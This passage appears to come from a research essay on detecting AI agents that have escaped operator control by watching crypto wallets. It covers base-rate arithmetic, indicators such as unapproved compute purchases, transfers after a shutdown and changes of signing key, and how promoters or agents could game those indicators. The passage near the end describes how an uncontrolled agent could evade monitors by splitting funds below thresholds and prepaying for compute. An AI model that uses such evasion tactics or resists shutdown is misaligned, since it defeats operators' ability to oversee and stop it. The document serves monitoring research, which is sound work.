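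### Three real cases among 1,003 alarms

Even an accurate balance makes a poor alarm if uncontrolled agents are rare. Suppose that ten uncontrolled agents exist, and that three of them have more than $100,000 in labelled wallets. Another 1,000 labelled wallets above that threshold belong to agents that their operators fully control. If a monitor flags every labelled wallet with more than $100,000, the chance that a flagged wallet belongs to an uncontrolled agent is

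3 / (3 + 1,000) ≈ 0.3%

The monitor also misses seven of the ten uncontrolled agents, because they have less money or no labelled wallet.

All these numbers are invented, and the true number of uncontrolled agents may be zero. But nearly every alarm will be false as long as ordinary operators have far more large wallets than uncontrolled agents do. A higher threshold wouldn't necessarily help, since there is no reason to think uncontrolled agents would have the largest balances.

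The audit would reduce false alarms. Suppose 900 of the operator-run wallets fall below $100,000 at liquidation value, while the three uncontrolled agents stay above it because they hold stablecoins. Then 3 of the 103 wallets still flagged would be real cases, or 2.9%. If 90 of the remaining 100 operators then prove that they can recover the money, the figure rises to 3 of 13, or 23%. An investigator could manage a list of 13, but the second improvement requires the operators' cooperation, and the list would still omit the other seven uncontrolled agents.

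### Events that would tell an investigator more

A well-funded operator can give an agent a balance of any size, so an event that rarely happens in operator-run wallets would be much better evidence that an agent is uncontrolled. In the same invented population, suppose that some event occurs in two of the three uncontrolled agents' wallets and in only ten (1%) of the operator-run wallets. Without any audit, a wallet with that event has a 2 in 12 (17%) chance of belonging to an uncontrolled agent, up from 0.3%. The event could also expose an uncontrolled agent with only $500 in a labelled wallet.

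Spending on computing without the operator's approval is a good candidate for an indicator. Qu and colleagues recommend watching for unusual patterns in how agents acquire computing resources. Bollinger and colleagues consider network traffic most useful but say that billing anomalies could complement it. A public observer might notice new payments of $344 a day, the price of eight H100s from DeepInfra, to a hosting company from a wallet previously used only to trade tokens. The observer couldn't tell whether the operator had approved the payments, and the operator, who could, might not be watching. It would therefore probably be best for hosting companies to ask an agent's registered operator about the first large purchase.

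Transfers that continue after an attempted shutdown would be more alarming. Detecting them requires comparing the transfer times on the blockchain with the shutdown time from the operator or host. Explanations other than the agent still running would have to be excluded first. For example, an x402 facilitator might submit a payment that the agent signed before it stopped, a separate script might share the key, or a thief might have copied it. The evidence would be much stronger if the transfers responded to something that happened after the shutdown, such as a new invoice.

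An operator could also test this by announcing a time, switching the agent off for a day, and letting anyone check whether the known wallets stop sending transactions. If they do, outsiders have some evidence that the off switch works for those wallets, but an agent with a hidden wallet could still pass the test.

The third event is a change in who can sign. If the owner's address in a wallet like TON's changes to one that nobody recognises, the operator may have lost the power to take the money back. Anyone can see this change as it happens. With an ordinary address, the nearest equivalent is a transfer of the whole balance to a new address. Operators also change keys after a leak and sell their projects, so the first step is to ask the operator. If the operator didn't know about the change, the problem is serious, though it might be an ordinary theft.

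Activity around the clock is much less useful. Ling and colleagues measured how strongly each payer's activity varied with the time of day, on a scale where zero means no variation. The median was 0.79 for customers of advertised services and 0.08 for wallets making purely fictitious payments. Those wallets also stayed active for a median of 220 days, compared with 16 for the customers. So a wallet that is active at all hours for months may well be run by a wash trader's script.

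### Would people and agents game it?

Ling and colleagues call the number of x402 payments a "Goodhart metric", after the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. Agent balances would have the same problem, because anyone promoting a token has a strong reason to inflate an agent's balance and advertise the agent as an "AI millionaire".

The reputation scores in the ERC-8004 registry show how easily an on-chain indicator can be manipulated. Owners are not allowed to review their own agents, but they can easily create new addresses and post reviews from those. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found that the median cost of manipulating a reputation was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains. Depending on the blockchain, it flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers as accounts acting together. On Base, removing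 the flagged reviewers' reviews left 87% of the rated agents with no valid reviews.

An audited balance would be much more expensive to fake. In the earlier pool example, an operator could add $5 million to a wallet's marked value by temporarily spending $207,107. Adding $5 million to the audited sum would take $5 million in stablecoins, sent through an exchange so that nobody links it to the operator. The operator could withdraw the money afterwards, so the real cost is the interest on borrowing it, which at 5% is about $685 for one day or $250,000 for a year. An auditor should therefore average the balance over many months and ignore peaks.

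Promoters could fake the events too. An operator who wanted to sell a token could announce that the agent had defied a shutdown, then send the transfers personally. This would cost almost nothing, and the story would probably spread faster than news of any balance. An auditor would therefore want the hosting company's own record that the machine was off, rather than rely on the operator's announcement.

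Agents trying to avoid attention have an easier task than promoters. Plover could divide its $514,545 among six addresses and stay below a $100,000 threshold at each. A capable model could learn about the threshold from published papers. Plover could also pay for computing in advance, which would turn a public balance into credit that only the seller can see. These precautions leave traces, such as the transfers that fund the six addresses, but the traces are useful only to someone who already suspects one of the wallets.

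The objection therefore seems decisive against a public ranking of agents by wealth, or an alarm triggered automatically when a balance reaches a fixed level. It is much weaker against an audit that starts for another reason, such as a hosting company's complaint, because neither a promoter nor an agent can change past transfers.
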